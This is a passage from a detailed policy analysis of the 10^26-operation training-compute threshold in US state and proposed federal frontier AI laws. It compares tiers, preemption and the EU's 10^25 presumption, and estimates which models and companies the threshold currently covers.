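OpenAI endorsed SB 315 and, on the day the Illinois House passed it, released a Frontier Governance Framework designed to match the three states' rules. It said those rules were "beginning to create a de facto national framework". In June it published a blueprint for adopting the state rules federally. A large developer has an interest in a single set of rules, particularly one it already follows.

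### Massachusetts, Utah and Michigan

Legislators in other states have also used the 10^26 threshold. Massachusetts S. 2630 includes it and, like the California and New York laws, leaves outside audits optional. The bill was at an early stage in June 2026, the cutoff for the comparison of state bills in *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

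Utah's HB 286 combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with the $500 million revenue test, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. The bill, written by Republican Doug Fiefia, would have made large developers publish a safety plan, along with a child protection plan for chatbots that had a million monthly users and that minors were likely to access. It passed a House committee without dissent. But on 12 February 2026 the White House told the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the Senate. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that Fiefia plans to reintroduce it in the coming session.

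Michigan's HB 4668 is the main exception to the pattern. According to CSIS, it covers developers based on their compute spending, with thresholds of $5 million for a model and $100 million over a year. At the price used for New York's distillation test, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations. The bill could therefore cover developers of much smaller models if they spent enough over the year.

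| Developer's training in one year | California, New York and Illinois | Michigan bill |
|---|---|---|
| One model with 9 × 10^25 operations, for $125 million | No duties | Covered |
| 25 models with 4.3 × 10^24 operations each, for $150 million in total | No duties | Covered |
| One model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations in 8-bit arithmetic, for $83 million | At least basic duties | Not covered |

The Michigan test is better suited to a company that builds many capable models below 10^26 operations. It would also cover a well-funded laboratory with no sales, which has only basic duties under the three enacted laws. But like SB 1047's cost condition, it depends on the price of computing.

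HB 4668 would also require independent audits. As of June 2026, CSIS described the bill as "not close to final approval" and thought the audit requirement might be dropped, as it was in California. CSIS found that states have enacted the more modest frontier bills, which match what the industry already does, while the most demanding ones have failed.

### From a discussion draft to H.R. 9925

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that they had not formally introduced it. The draft covered subjects from workforce training to international standards. Its duties for frontier developers covered transparency, incident reporting, whistleblowers and independent verification, according to the Future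 of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would also have preempted state laws for three years.

After seven weeks of comments, Obernolte and Trahan turned the parts of the draft on the Commerce Department into a separate bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or FRONTIER Act. A copy of their announcement on Capitol Releases describes the new preemption clause as narrower. It also quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who called it the best AI safety bill in any jurisdiction but saw flaws in it.

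Sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The version on Trahan's website (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) is dated 22 July. It appears to be the same bill, because PolicyRisk's summary of the bill as introduced (*FRONTIER Act*) gives the same figures for operations, revenue and spending.

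The bill defines a frontier model almost exactly as California does, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations and nearly the same rule for counting later training. It counts any "substantial modification" where California counts any "material" one. The term fits slightly awkwardly in a count of computing, because the bill defines it as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed, such as a new feature or the release of its weights. Such changes may take almost no computing, and the definition applies only to models already over the threshold. Continued training of a model below the threshold would probably count as fine-tuning anyway.

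The definition of a frontier developer may have a larger effect. Under California's wording, two companies can probably take a model past 10^26 operations between them without either becoming a frontier developer. The federal bill drops the words "the person has used, or intends to use" and refers to the model's total, which makes it easier to treat the company that finishes the training as the developer. The same reading could cover a company that slightly fine-tunes an open-weight model whose original training took 5 × 10^26 operations. That company would then have to publish a transparency report before releasing its version.

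### Spending decides the federal tiers

The bill has three tiers, and each includes the duties of the tiers below it. Obernolte and Trahan replaced the states' $500 million revenue test with a combination of revenue and spending on AI development, both measured over the preceding 36 months.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
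| Frontier developer | No condition | No condition | Transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework; annual compliance audit; registration; regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier, with reports at least every six months |

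The revenue condition for the large tier averages about $17 million a year, a thirtieth of the states' figure, so the spending condition is usually harder to meet. Spending includes training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, regardless of how the company accounts for them. A developer must check whether it meets the conditions on the first day of every month, whereas the states look at the previous calendar year.

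The federal and state tests would sort some companies differently:

| Developer's annual revenue | AI development spending over three years | State tier | Federal tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3 billion | Basic | Basic |
| $30 million | $3 billion | Basic | Large |
| $600 million | $800 million | Large | Basic |
| $20 billion | $30 billion | Large | Very large |

The second row is the improvement, because the federal bill would require a safety framework from a company that has small sales but an enormous research budget and can afford to write one. The first row is harder to justify. A large developer must meet both conditions, so a laboratory like Safe Superintelligence, which sells nothing, could spend billions of dollars and remain in the lowest tier.

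The bill counts the revenue and spending of a developer's affiliates, but its definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, this would exclude a parent company that owned a laboratory directly, so the parent's revenue would not count. The sponsors probably did not intend this.

The upper two tiers have different kinds of review. A large developer's auditor would check whether the company had followed its own framework. A very large developer would also need an "independent verification organization", licensed by Commerce, to judge whether the framework and other precautions were adequate. The adequacy test, whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, is much more demanding than the auditor's check.

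The bill would also enforce the basic duties more strictly than California and New York do. Those states reserve their main fines for large frontier developers, while under the federal bill any frontier developer could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each further day would count as another violation.

### A threshold that officials could only raise

Section 3(f) would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise, but not lower, the 10^26 threshold and the revenue and spending figures by regulation. The Under Secretary would have to review the figures at least every two years, and any increase would take effect at least 180 days after publication.

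The federal bill would be more flexible than the laws in the three states, where only legislators can change the threshold, but it would allow changes in only one direction. Biden's 2023 order and SB 1047 would both have let officials raise or lower the threshold.

The restriction fits poorly with the bill's criteria. The Under Secretary would have to set each threshold at the level that best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leaves out the rest, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Cheaper hardware can be a reason to raise the threshold, because more companies can then exceed it, while better algorithms can be a reason to lower it. If developers learned to match today's 10^26-operation models with 10^25 operations, the new models would be just as dangerous but fall outside the law. The Under Secretary would have to consider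 such advances but could not lower the threshold in response, so Congress would need to pass another act.

One argument for the restriction is that a company planning a training run would know that officials could not extend the law to models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and Congress would keep the decision to regulate smaller developers. But over time the threshold would miss more models that warrant regulation, which matters more for safety than covering models that don't.

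### A power to stop a model

The bill would tie the 10^26-operations threshold to a stronger power than any enacted state law does. Under section 8, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days in most cases. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it by making a new finding. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

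The Secretary could issue an order only after finding a particular danger, and would bear the burden of proof if the developer asked for a hearing. The 10^26-operations threshold would only determine which models the Secretary could act against. That is a serious limit, because the Secretary normally could not act against a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, even if tests showed that it was dangerous.

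However, orders could extend to some smaller models. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, an order would also apply to modified versions of the model it named and to later models trained in substantial part on that model's outputs. This brings back part of the distillation test that New York had dropped. But an order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and others who knowingly acted with them, so an unconnected competitor could distil the same model without violating the order.

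### A federal order without a compute threshold

President Trump took a different approach in Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June 2026, two days before Obernolte and Trahan released their draft. The order asks companies to voluntarily let the government examine "covered frontier models" for 30 days before they give other trusted partners access. It has no compute threshold and, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), doesn't define a covered frontier model. Instead, it told the National Security Agency and other bodies to develop classified tests of cyber capability by 1 August, and a model's results would determine whether it was covered.

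Unlike Biden's order, Trump's covers models based on one kind of dangerous capability, breaking into computers. A small model could qualify if it was unusually good at this, and a model trained with 10^27 operations would not if it was poor at it. This is closer to what Governor Newsom had asked for when he vetoed SB 1047.

Like other capability tests, these can be run only once a model exists, and classified tests are difficult for a company to apply to its own model. These problems matter less in a voluntary scheme, where a company faces no penalty for misjudging whether its model qualifies. The tests also cover only cyberattacks, so a model that could help design a biological weapon might not qualify. The Congressional Research Service says the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part.

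Events in the spring help to explain the focus on cyber capability. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software flaws on its own, and the White House briefly considered a compulsory review, according to CSIS. On 12 June the government went beyond its new voluntary scheme and issued an export control directive that blocked foreign citizens' access to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. Because the directive named the models, it did not need a general threshold.

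### What federal preemption would do

Congress can override state frontier laws by statute, and courts can block them if they conflict with federal law or the Constitution, but a president can't repeal them. Executive Order 14365, the December 2025 order against state AI laws, instead told the attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging such laws. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund.

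Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes lawsuits by Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which has no compute threshold. Colorado replaced the act in May 2026 before any court ruled, so the cases did not settle how far federal power extends. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's is preempted where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

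Congress has that authority but has been reluctant to use it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. When the Great American AI Act draft proposed a three-year freeze, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it.

The FRONTIER Act as introduced would preempt fewer kinds of law, but with no time limit. Keith reports that Fiefia criticised a three-year clause in the "Frontier AI Act", but that clause was in the June draft. Section 9 of the July text would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting, or transparency about catastrophic risk. States could still protect minors, regulate the companies and people who use AI, and apply general laws.

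The word "new" leaves room to argue that duties already in force would survive. But the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), released with the bill, lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause is aimed at. Their whistleblower protections would be more likely to survive, since retaliation against employees isn't one of the three areas.

Section 9 is also broader than the rest of the bill, because its ban on state duties covers developers of any AI model, while the federal duties apply only above 10^26 operations. That threshold would therefore become the lower limit for this kind of regulation nationwide. For example, a state could not require a risk report for a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, even though federal law would not require one either. If the Under Secretary raised the threshold to 10^27, models between 10^26 and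 10^27 would lose their federal duties, and states could not replace them. Michigan's bill would be largely void.

On 19 November Trahan released an outline that replaces the clause with "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A state could presumably set a threshold below 10^26. But it may be hard to decide which law is more protective. California requires a safety framework from a company with $600 million in annual revenue and $800 million in AI spending over three years, while the July bill doesn't require one from such a company. For a company with $30 million in revenue and $3 billion in spending, the July bill is stricter. A court might have to compare the laws duty by duty, or even company by company.

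At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued for one standard in all 50 states, as Keith reports. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. Fiefia opposed broad preemption but thought the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, the main subject of his Utah bill.

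The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. The new version would also add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. H.R. 9925 itself will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, unless Congress passes it first. At the end of November, Trahan had not released the new version's full text, which will determine whether officials can lower the threshold as well as raise it.

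## Which models and companies the figure reaches in 2026

The state laws apply only to developers with a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Regulators publish no list of those models, and most developers of closed models keep their training compute secret. Public counts therefore depend on outside estimates, mainly Epoch AI's, and the counts vary.

### None, three or four models

CSIS reports that Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* claims instead that no current model meets the threshold, which it puts "several orders of magnitude" above current training runs.

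The Brookings claim is wrong. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 4.6 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 3, and rates that estimate as high-precision. A rough calculation supports it: at 40% utilisation, xAI's 100,000 H100s would have needed about 133 days for that many operations, which fits between July 2024, when the cluster reached that size, and Grok 3's release in February 2025. The estimate would have to be more than four times too high for Grok 3 to fall below the threshold. GPT-4, released two years earlier, was probably within a factor of five of the threshold.

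Brookings also says that SB 53 covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. This count is hard to reconcile with its claim about models, since a company becomes a frontier developer only when it trains, or starts to train, a model above 10^26 operations. Brookings does not name xAI, for which the evidence of such training is strongest.

GPT-4.5 is a less certain case. The Epoch AI list that includes Grok 3 puts GPT-4.5 at only 6.4 × 10^25 operations, apparently based on its benchmark scores. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation, the low ends of those ranges give 1.2 × 10^26 operations and the high ends give 5.7 × 10^26. The smallest and shortest run would fall below the threshold only if utilisation was under about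 32%. Epoch AI says it has better evidence for the cluster and the training time than for total operations, so CSIS is probably right to include the model.

Epoch AI also lists Claude Opus 4 above the threshold, at 1.5 × 10^26, although CSIS does not count it. This estimate is much weaker because Epoch AI bases it on the likely size of Anthropic's earlier models. Epoch AI thinks the true figure is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. Based on public evidence, two models are almost certainly above the threshold, one probably is, and one possibly is. All four came out in 2025.

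### What outsiders cannot see

The count of four is almost certainly too low for late 2026. In May, Sexton listed seven models as the current frontier, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the seven is among the four counted here. Yet in September, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 operations.

The word "known" matters because Epoch AI's charts show only models for which it has estimates, as its *Data on AI Models* explains. When a developer publishes neither a model's size nor its hardware, Epoch AI often estimates the training compute from the model's benchmark scores. It does this by fitting a curve for each benchmark that relates scores to compute, using models whose training compute it knows.

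When Epoch AI tried this method on models with known totals, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold, but the developer actually used 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it. An error of that size matters little in a study of long-term trends, but it can change whether a law appears to apply to a model.

Epoch AI lists 33 models above 10^25 operations but gives no number for eight of them, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so their scores reflect computing done after training as well as during it.

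Leading developers have enough chips to pass 10^26. Epoch AI's Josh You estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* If those chips performed like H100s, a tenth of them could reach 10^26 operations in 58 days at 40% utilisation. By November 2026 the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. At the same utilisation, it could reach 10^26 operations in about 46 hours.

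Having the chips does not prove that a company used them on one model. Epoch AI found that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, though earlier GPTs had each used more than the last. According to Transformer, this was because OpenAI needed its chips to serve users and run experiments, and could improve its models more cheaply by training them to reason than by making pre-training larger. GPT-5 may still be above 10^26 operations, because the hardware estimate for GPT-4.5 is well above that figure.

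How far the largest models now exceed the threshold is uncertain. You's forecast was that no new pre-training run would reach 10^27 operations until 2027. In November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, put the leading models at roughly 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Both could be right, because You's forecast covered only pre-training, and reinforcement learning adds to the total. Sacks gave a round number while arguing about policy, so it is weak evidence of the compute used for any particular model.

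### Which companies have probably crossed

| Company | Public evidence | Model above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26, Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 | Almost certainly |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5's hardware implies 1.2 × 10^26 to 5.7 × 10^26 | Probably |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, a speculative estimate | Probably by now |
| Google | No figure for recent models, but very large computing resources | Probably by now |
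| Meta | Llama 4 Behemoth at 5.2 × 10^25 while still in training | Unclear |
| Microsoft | No model on Epoch AI's list | Unclear |

SB 53 covers more companies than xAI and OpenAI, the only two that CSIS concludes it would cover in practice. CSIS treats the lack of a published estimate as a sign that a model is below the threshold, and leaves out the lower tier, which has no revenue test.

Developers' own filings are a better guide to which companies accept that they are covered, but they need not reveal training compute. SB 53's basic transparency report, for example, can leave it out. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, designed to match the three states' rules, suggests that OpenAI regards itself as a large frontier developer. But publishing a framework does not show which of a company's models crossed 10^26, and a cautious company might publish one before any model had. Starting in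 2027, New York's list will name large frontier developers but will not show their operation counts.

### Thirty models by 2027, or ten, or eighty

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how fast the number of models above the threshold will grow. Epoch AI estimates the largest training run in each future year from spending on hardware, chip performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then assumes that the training compute of other models will be distributed below the largest run in roughly the same pattern as since 2010, with an adjustment for how many developers stay close to the leader. Finally, it projects the number of notable models released each year and counts those above 10^26.

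| Scenario | Models above 10^26 at the start of 2027 | By 2030 | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 | $30 billion |
| Median | About 30 | 235 | $200 billion |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 | $1 trillion |

In the median scenario, the largest training runs keep growing 4.6-fold a year. In the conservative scenario, investment levels off once companies finish the clusters they are already building, and only about three models a year come close to the largest.

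As the end of 2026 approaches, four models can be identified as over the threshold, fewer than the ten predicted in even the conservative scenario. Secrecy explains some of the shortfall, and the pause in pre-training growth may explain the rest. If four of Sexton's seven frontier models have crossed the threshold without outsiders knowing, the total is already about eight. Reaching the median estimate of thirty would require many more undisclosed runs. The conservative estimate looks easier to defend for now, although the median could still prove right later in the decade.

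The number of models subject to the laws could exceed all of these projections. Epoch AI counts each new training run once, so DeepSeek's V3 and the R1 model built on it count as one model. California requires a transparency report for every new frontier model and every substantially modified version of one. A developer that releases four such versions of one large model would publish four reports but add only one model to Epoch AI's count.

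Growth at this pace would also make the choice between the American and European thresholds less important. On CSIS's figures, about one in six models above 10^25 is also above 10^26. Sexton cites projections for 2030 of 357 models above 10^25 and 239 above 10^26, or two in three. The real share will probably be lower, because Epoch AI's data miss more of the models far behind the frontier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), another forecast from Epoch AI's data, considers several ways releases might be distributed by training compute and estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028.

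### The EU's lower and softer line

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. According to CSIS, the Act's basic duties (technical documentation and a copyright policy) start at 10^23 operations.

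Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn quote the European Commission as saying that it set the higher threshold because the capabilities of models above it "are not yet well enough understood". The same reasoning could justify the American figure, but the EU chose a number that models on the market had already passed. CSIS counts about eighteen models, all of them above the EU threshold.

Unlike the state thresholds, the EU's allows exceptions in both directions. Maldonado explains in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that a developer above 10^25 can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 if its capabilities are high enough, and it can amend the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. The drawback is less certainty, since a company that trains an unusually capable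 model with 5 × 10^24 operations cannot be sure from its compute records that it will avoid the heavier duties.

Since January 2025 the US Treasury has prohibited some American investments in Chinese companies whose AI systems were trained with more than 10^25 operations, or 10^24 if the training data is mainly biological sequences. Investors must notify the Treasury of certain other deals when the system was trained with 10^23 operations or more. These lower thresholds suit a rule about foreign competitors, because a threshold of 10^26 would miss most Chinese models.

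A domestic safety law with a 10^25 threshold would affect a different group of developers. Sacks was opposing a proposed cutoff at that level when he made his remarks, and he said it could burden smaller developers and help better-funded ones. He is right that smaller companies could cross it, because a run of 10^25 operations costs only about $14 million at 2024 prices. How much the law would hurt them depends on its duties, since a short transparency report would cost far less than annual audits.

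### Four invented cases

The table applies five texts to four hypothetical models. Each is a general-purpose model trained entirely by its developer. "State laws" means the definition that California, New York and Illinois now share, although some duties in New York and Illinois have not yet taken effect.

| Case | 2023 order | Final SB 1047 | RAISE Act, June 2025 | State laws | EU presumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
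| **A.** 2 × 10^26 operations, $80 million compute cost, $2 billion revenue | Reportable | Not covered | Not covered | All duties | Applies |
| **B.** 2 × 10^26 operations, $150 million compute cost, $100 million revenue | Reportable | Covered | Covered | Basic duties | Applies |
| **C.** 6 × 10^25 in pre-training plus 5 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning, $90 million compute cost, $10 billion revenue | Unclear | Not covered | Not covered | All duties | Applies |
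| **D.** Distilled model, 10^24 operations, $6 million compute cost | Not reportable | Probably not covered | Depends on the original model and the developer's total spending | No duties | Does not apply, but the Commission could designate the model |

The two laws with a cost condition would have covered only company B. They would have missed company A, which has 20 times B's revenue, and company C, which has 100 times B's revenue. The low cost in case A is realistic, because 2 × 10^26 operations would cost about $83 million on the newer chip from the SB 1047 example, using 8-bit arithmetic.

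Case C is unclear under the 2023 order because the order did not specify whether reinforcement learning counted. If it did, the total was 1.1 × 10^26 operations and the company had to report. If only pre-training counted, the model was 40% below the threshold. The state laws add the two stages together, so the model exceeds their threshold. It also exceeds the EU threshold whether or not reinforcement learning counts, because pre-training alone used six times that amount.

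Suppose instead that company C started from another developer's open-weight model, which had already been trained with 6 × 10^25 operations. Under California's wording, company C probably would not be a frontier developer, because it did only part of the training itself. SB 1047's rule for fine-tuned models would not have covered the new model either, because it applied only to copies of a covered model, and the original was too small to be one.

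The state laws also leave unclear whether operations used to generate synthetic data count. If a company used 9 × 10^25 operations for training and another 2 × 10^25 to generate private training data, the European Commission would count 1.1 × 10^26, but under the state laws the model could be on either side of the threshold.

That European rule could bring case D above 10^25. A model with 500 billion active parameters uses roughly two operations per parameter, or 10^12 in total, to produce one token. If the developer used such a model to generate nine trillion tokens for training the smaller one, and kept them private, this would add 9 × 10^24 operations and bring the total to 10^25. Few developers would need that much data for a $6 million model, but the rule also counts samples they generate and discard.

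If case D were a model trained mainly on biological sequences, the 2023 order would have covered it, because 10^24 operations is ten times that order's threshold for such models.

### How well compute identifies dangerous models

All these results depend on training compute being a usable sign of what a model can do. Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, disputed this in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing fast, so fixed thresholds are likely to fail. Heim and Koessler, who argued the same year for using compute as a first filter, accept much of that uncertainty.

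The evidence since then supports Hooker on one point, that training compute is a poor way to rank the leading models. xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, according to Transformer, but it did not appear markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. However, a first filter only has to separate the leading models from other models, and a law that covers all three of these works equally well whichever is best.

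The case against the threshold would be stronger if a model far below 10^26 operations matched or beat one above it. This may have happened with GPT-4.5. You believes that OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet, an updated version of a model that Epoch AI estimates took 3.6 × 10^25 operations. Coding ability matters for cyberattacks, one of the main dangers these laws address. This is one skill and a secondhand account of OpenAI's opinion, but it suggests that using several times more training compute does not guarantee that a model will be better at a dangerous skill.

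New designs could let more highly capable models fall below the threshold. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn cite Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. If the same reduction held for the largest models, a developer could match the performance of a 10^26-operation model with about 1.7 × 10^25 operations. Results from research models do not always hold at that scale, but a few such reductions would make a fixed threshold much less informative.

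The usual reply is that leading companies can also apply better methods to their biggest runs and stay ahead, so a new and dangerous ability will probably appear first in a model above the threshold. This is a good argument for 10^26 as an early warning, but it does not address developers who reproduce the same ability two years later with a tenth of the compute. By then a state would know about the danger from the first company's reports but would have no duties to impose on these later developers.

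Maldonado adds that developers can make a small model from a powerful one without a large training run. Her examples are distillation, quantization (storing the weights with fewer digits), pruning (removing some of them) and sparse upcycling (turning an existing model into a mixture of experts). The state definition handles most of these better than she suggests. A developer that quantizes, prunes or upcycles its own frontier model is modifying an earlier model, so the original training probably still counts towards the total. Distillation is the gap in the definition, because a distilled model starts with new weights or someone else's.

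It is still hard to tell how large the gap is. In July 2026 senior American officials accused Chinese developers of distilling American models to build Kimi K3, a strong new model, and other systems. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* points out that no outsider knows how much of Kimi's ability came from distillation and how much from its developers' own work. The same article reports a leaked comment by DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, that he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model but could get only 16,000. He would have had less reason to complain if distillation were an easy substitute for training compute.

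Some of a reasoning model's ability comes from computing it does while answering, which no threshold counts. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10^14 operations to write 1,000 tokens. If it first writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about a hundred times as many and may give a much better answer, but its training total stays the same. Epoch AI finds that its index of AI capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason.

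Even so, developers must train a model to use that extra time well. They do this mostly with reinforcement learning, which the state laws count. The laws' cumulative total therefore captures part of the shift to reasoning that the 2023 order might have missed, but it excludes the computation a model uses to answer users, however long it runs. In 2025 Epoch AI's researchers expected the rapid growth in reinforcement learning to slow within little more than a year, because it was approaching the scale of pre-training.

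Maldonado also expects the opposite error, that a threshold meant for a handful of systems will end up covering a couple of hundred and impose risk frameworks, audits and reports on developers whose models pose no catastrophic danger. Falling prices make this plausible. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. If rental prices fell to match, a $139 million training run would cost about $28 million after four years. But under the state laws, a company with less than $500 million in revenue would have only the basic duties, and only Illinois will require audits. Her objection therefore applies mainly to large companies with unremarkable models, and those companies can afford the paperwork.

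Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn suggest that a developer could avoid the law by stopping training just below the threshold and releasing a less reliable model than it would have otherwise. That seems unlikely at the frontier, where giving up further training would cost far more than publishing a safety framework. A smaller company planning a run at 1.1 × 10^26 operations would have a stronger motive to do this, although its basic duties under the law would be light.

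Maldonado and Sexton would prefer definitions based on capability. Maldonado wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop one with industry and keep it up to date. That would address both kinds of error, but developers could not know before training whether they had duties. The EU uses a numerical threshold, but developers can contest their classification and regulators can designate other models. This gives developers advance notice and allows later correction. Of the approaches in use, it comes closest to the first filter that Heim and Koessler describe.

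### Regulating the company instead

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed choosing which companies to regulate by their characteristics, such as total spending on AI research and development, instead of by the compute used to train a particular model. A company's security, internal use of AI and research practices can create risks regardless of which of its models is largest.

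OpenAI's 2025 figures illustrate the advantage of measuring a company's spending rather than the compute used to train one model. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, while its annual spending on research and development compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion to about $9 billion. Experiments accounted for much of that work, and a count for one finished model leaves them out.

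A small laboratory that found a much cheaper way to train a dangerous model could stay under any spending threshold, just as it could stay under 10^26 operations. Research budgets are also harder for outsiders to check than a public company's revenue, and a corporate group would have to decide which costs belong to AI.

The laws already combine the two approaches. In the three states, a model's compute determines whether its developer has any duties, and the developer's revenue determines how many. The FRONTIER Act goes further towards regulating by company. *AI #179 Part 2*, by thezvi, notes that the Act's full licensing scheme applies only above very high levels of revenue and AI spending. But the bill would not cover even a company that spends $10 billion over three years if none of its models, finished or in training, was meant to pass 10^26 operations.

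## Why the figure outlived the order

President Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 did not change the state laws, because each one states the 10^26-operations threshold in its own definition of a frontier model and does not refer to the order. If legislators had covered "any model reportable under Executive Order 14110", courts would have had to decide what the definition meant after the order was revoked.

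No state had a frontier AI law when Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 four months earlier, and Bores did not introduce the RAISE Act until March. Legislators in three states, and later the sponsors of the federal FRONTIER Act, therefore chose 10^26 after its original legal basis had disappeared. The states were free to do this because their laws did not depend on the order, but that does not explain why they wanted the same number. Sponsors and committee staff gave few reasons for keeping it, so most of the evidence is indirect and comes from who copied which text, when, and what they changed.

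### A ready-made federal figure

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), written before the revocation, confirms that the bill used the same threshold as Biden's order. CSIS calls the order's threshold the reference point for most state bills.

A sponsor who copies an existing number can also point to the precedent instead of having to defend a new one. *Comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Weil, Arnold and colleagues, 2025), a submission by LawAI staff, compares thresholds to speed limits, where 65 miles an hour is no easier to justify than 66. Likewise, no evidence favours 10^26 over 2 × 10^26.

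However, legislators kept using the number after the order lost its force, which suggests that federal standing was not its main attraction. A statement supporting SB 1047 on Wiener's California Senate website had already given the order's doubtful future as a reason for California to act. Although SB 1047 was vetoed, it replaced the order as the precedent. By July 2025, Assembly staff were comparing SB 53's threshold with those in SB 1047 and the EU's AI Act, and did not cite the order. The first version of New York's bill also followed SB 1047.

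Legislators also copied selectively from the order. None of the three states adopted its threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models, which had the same federal standing as the 10^26 figure.

Trump's order of June 2026 offered a newer federal standard, based on classified tests of cyber capability. Illinois legislators could not have followed it, since they had passed their bill in May. But Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act seven weeks after the order was signed, and they kept 10^26. Federal standing explains how the number first reached California much better than it explains the number's later use.

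### The same people on successive texts

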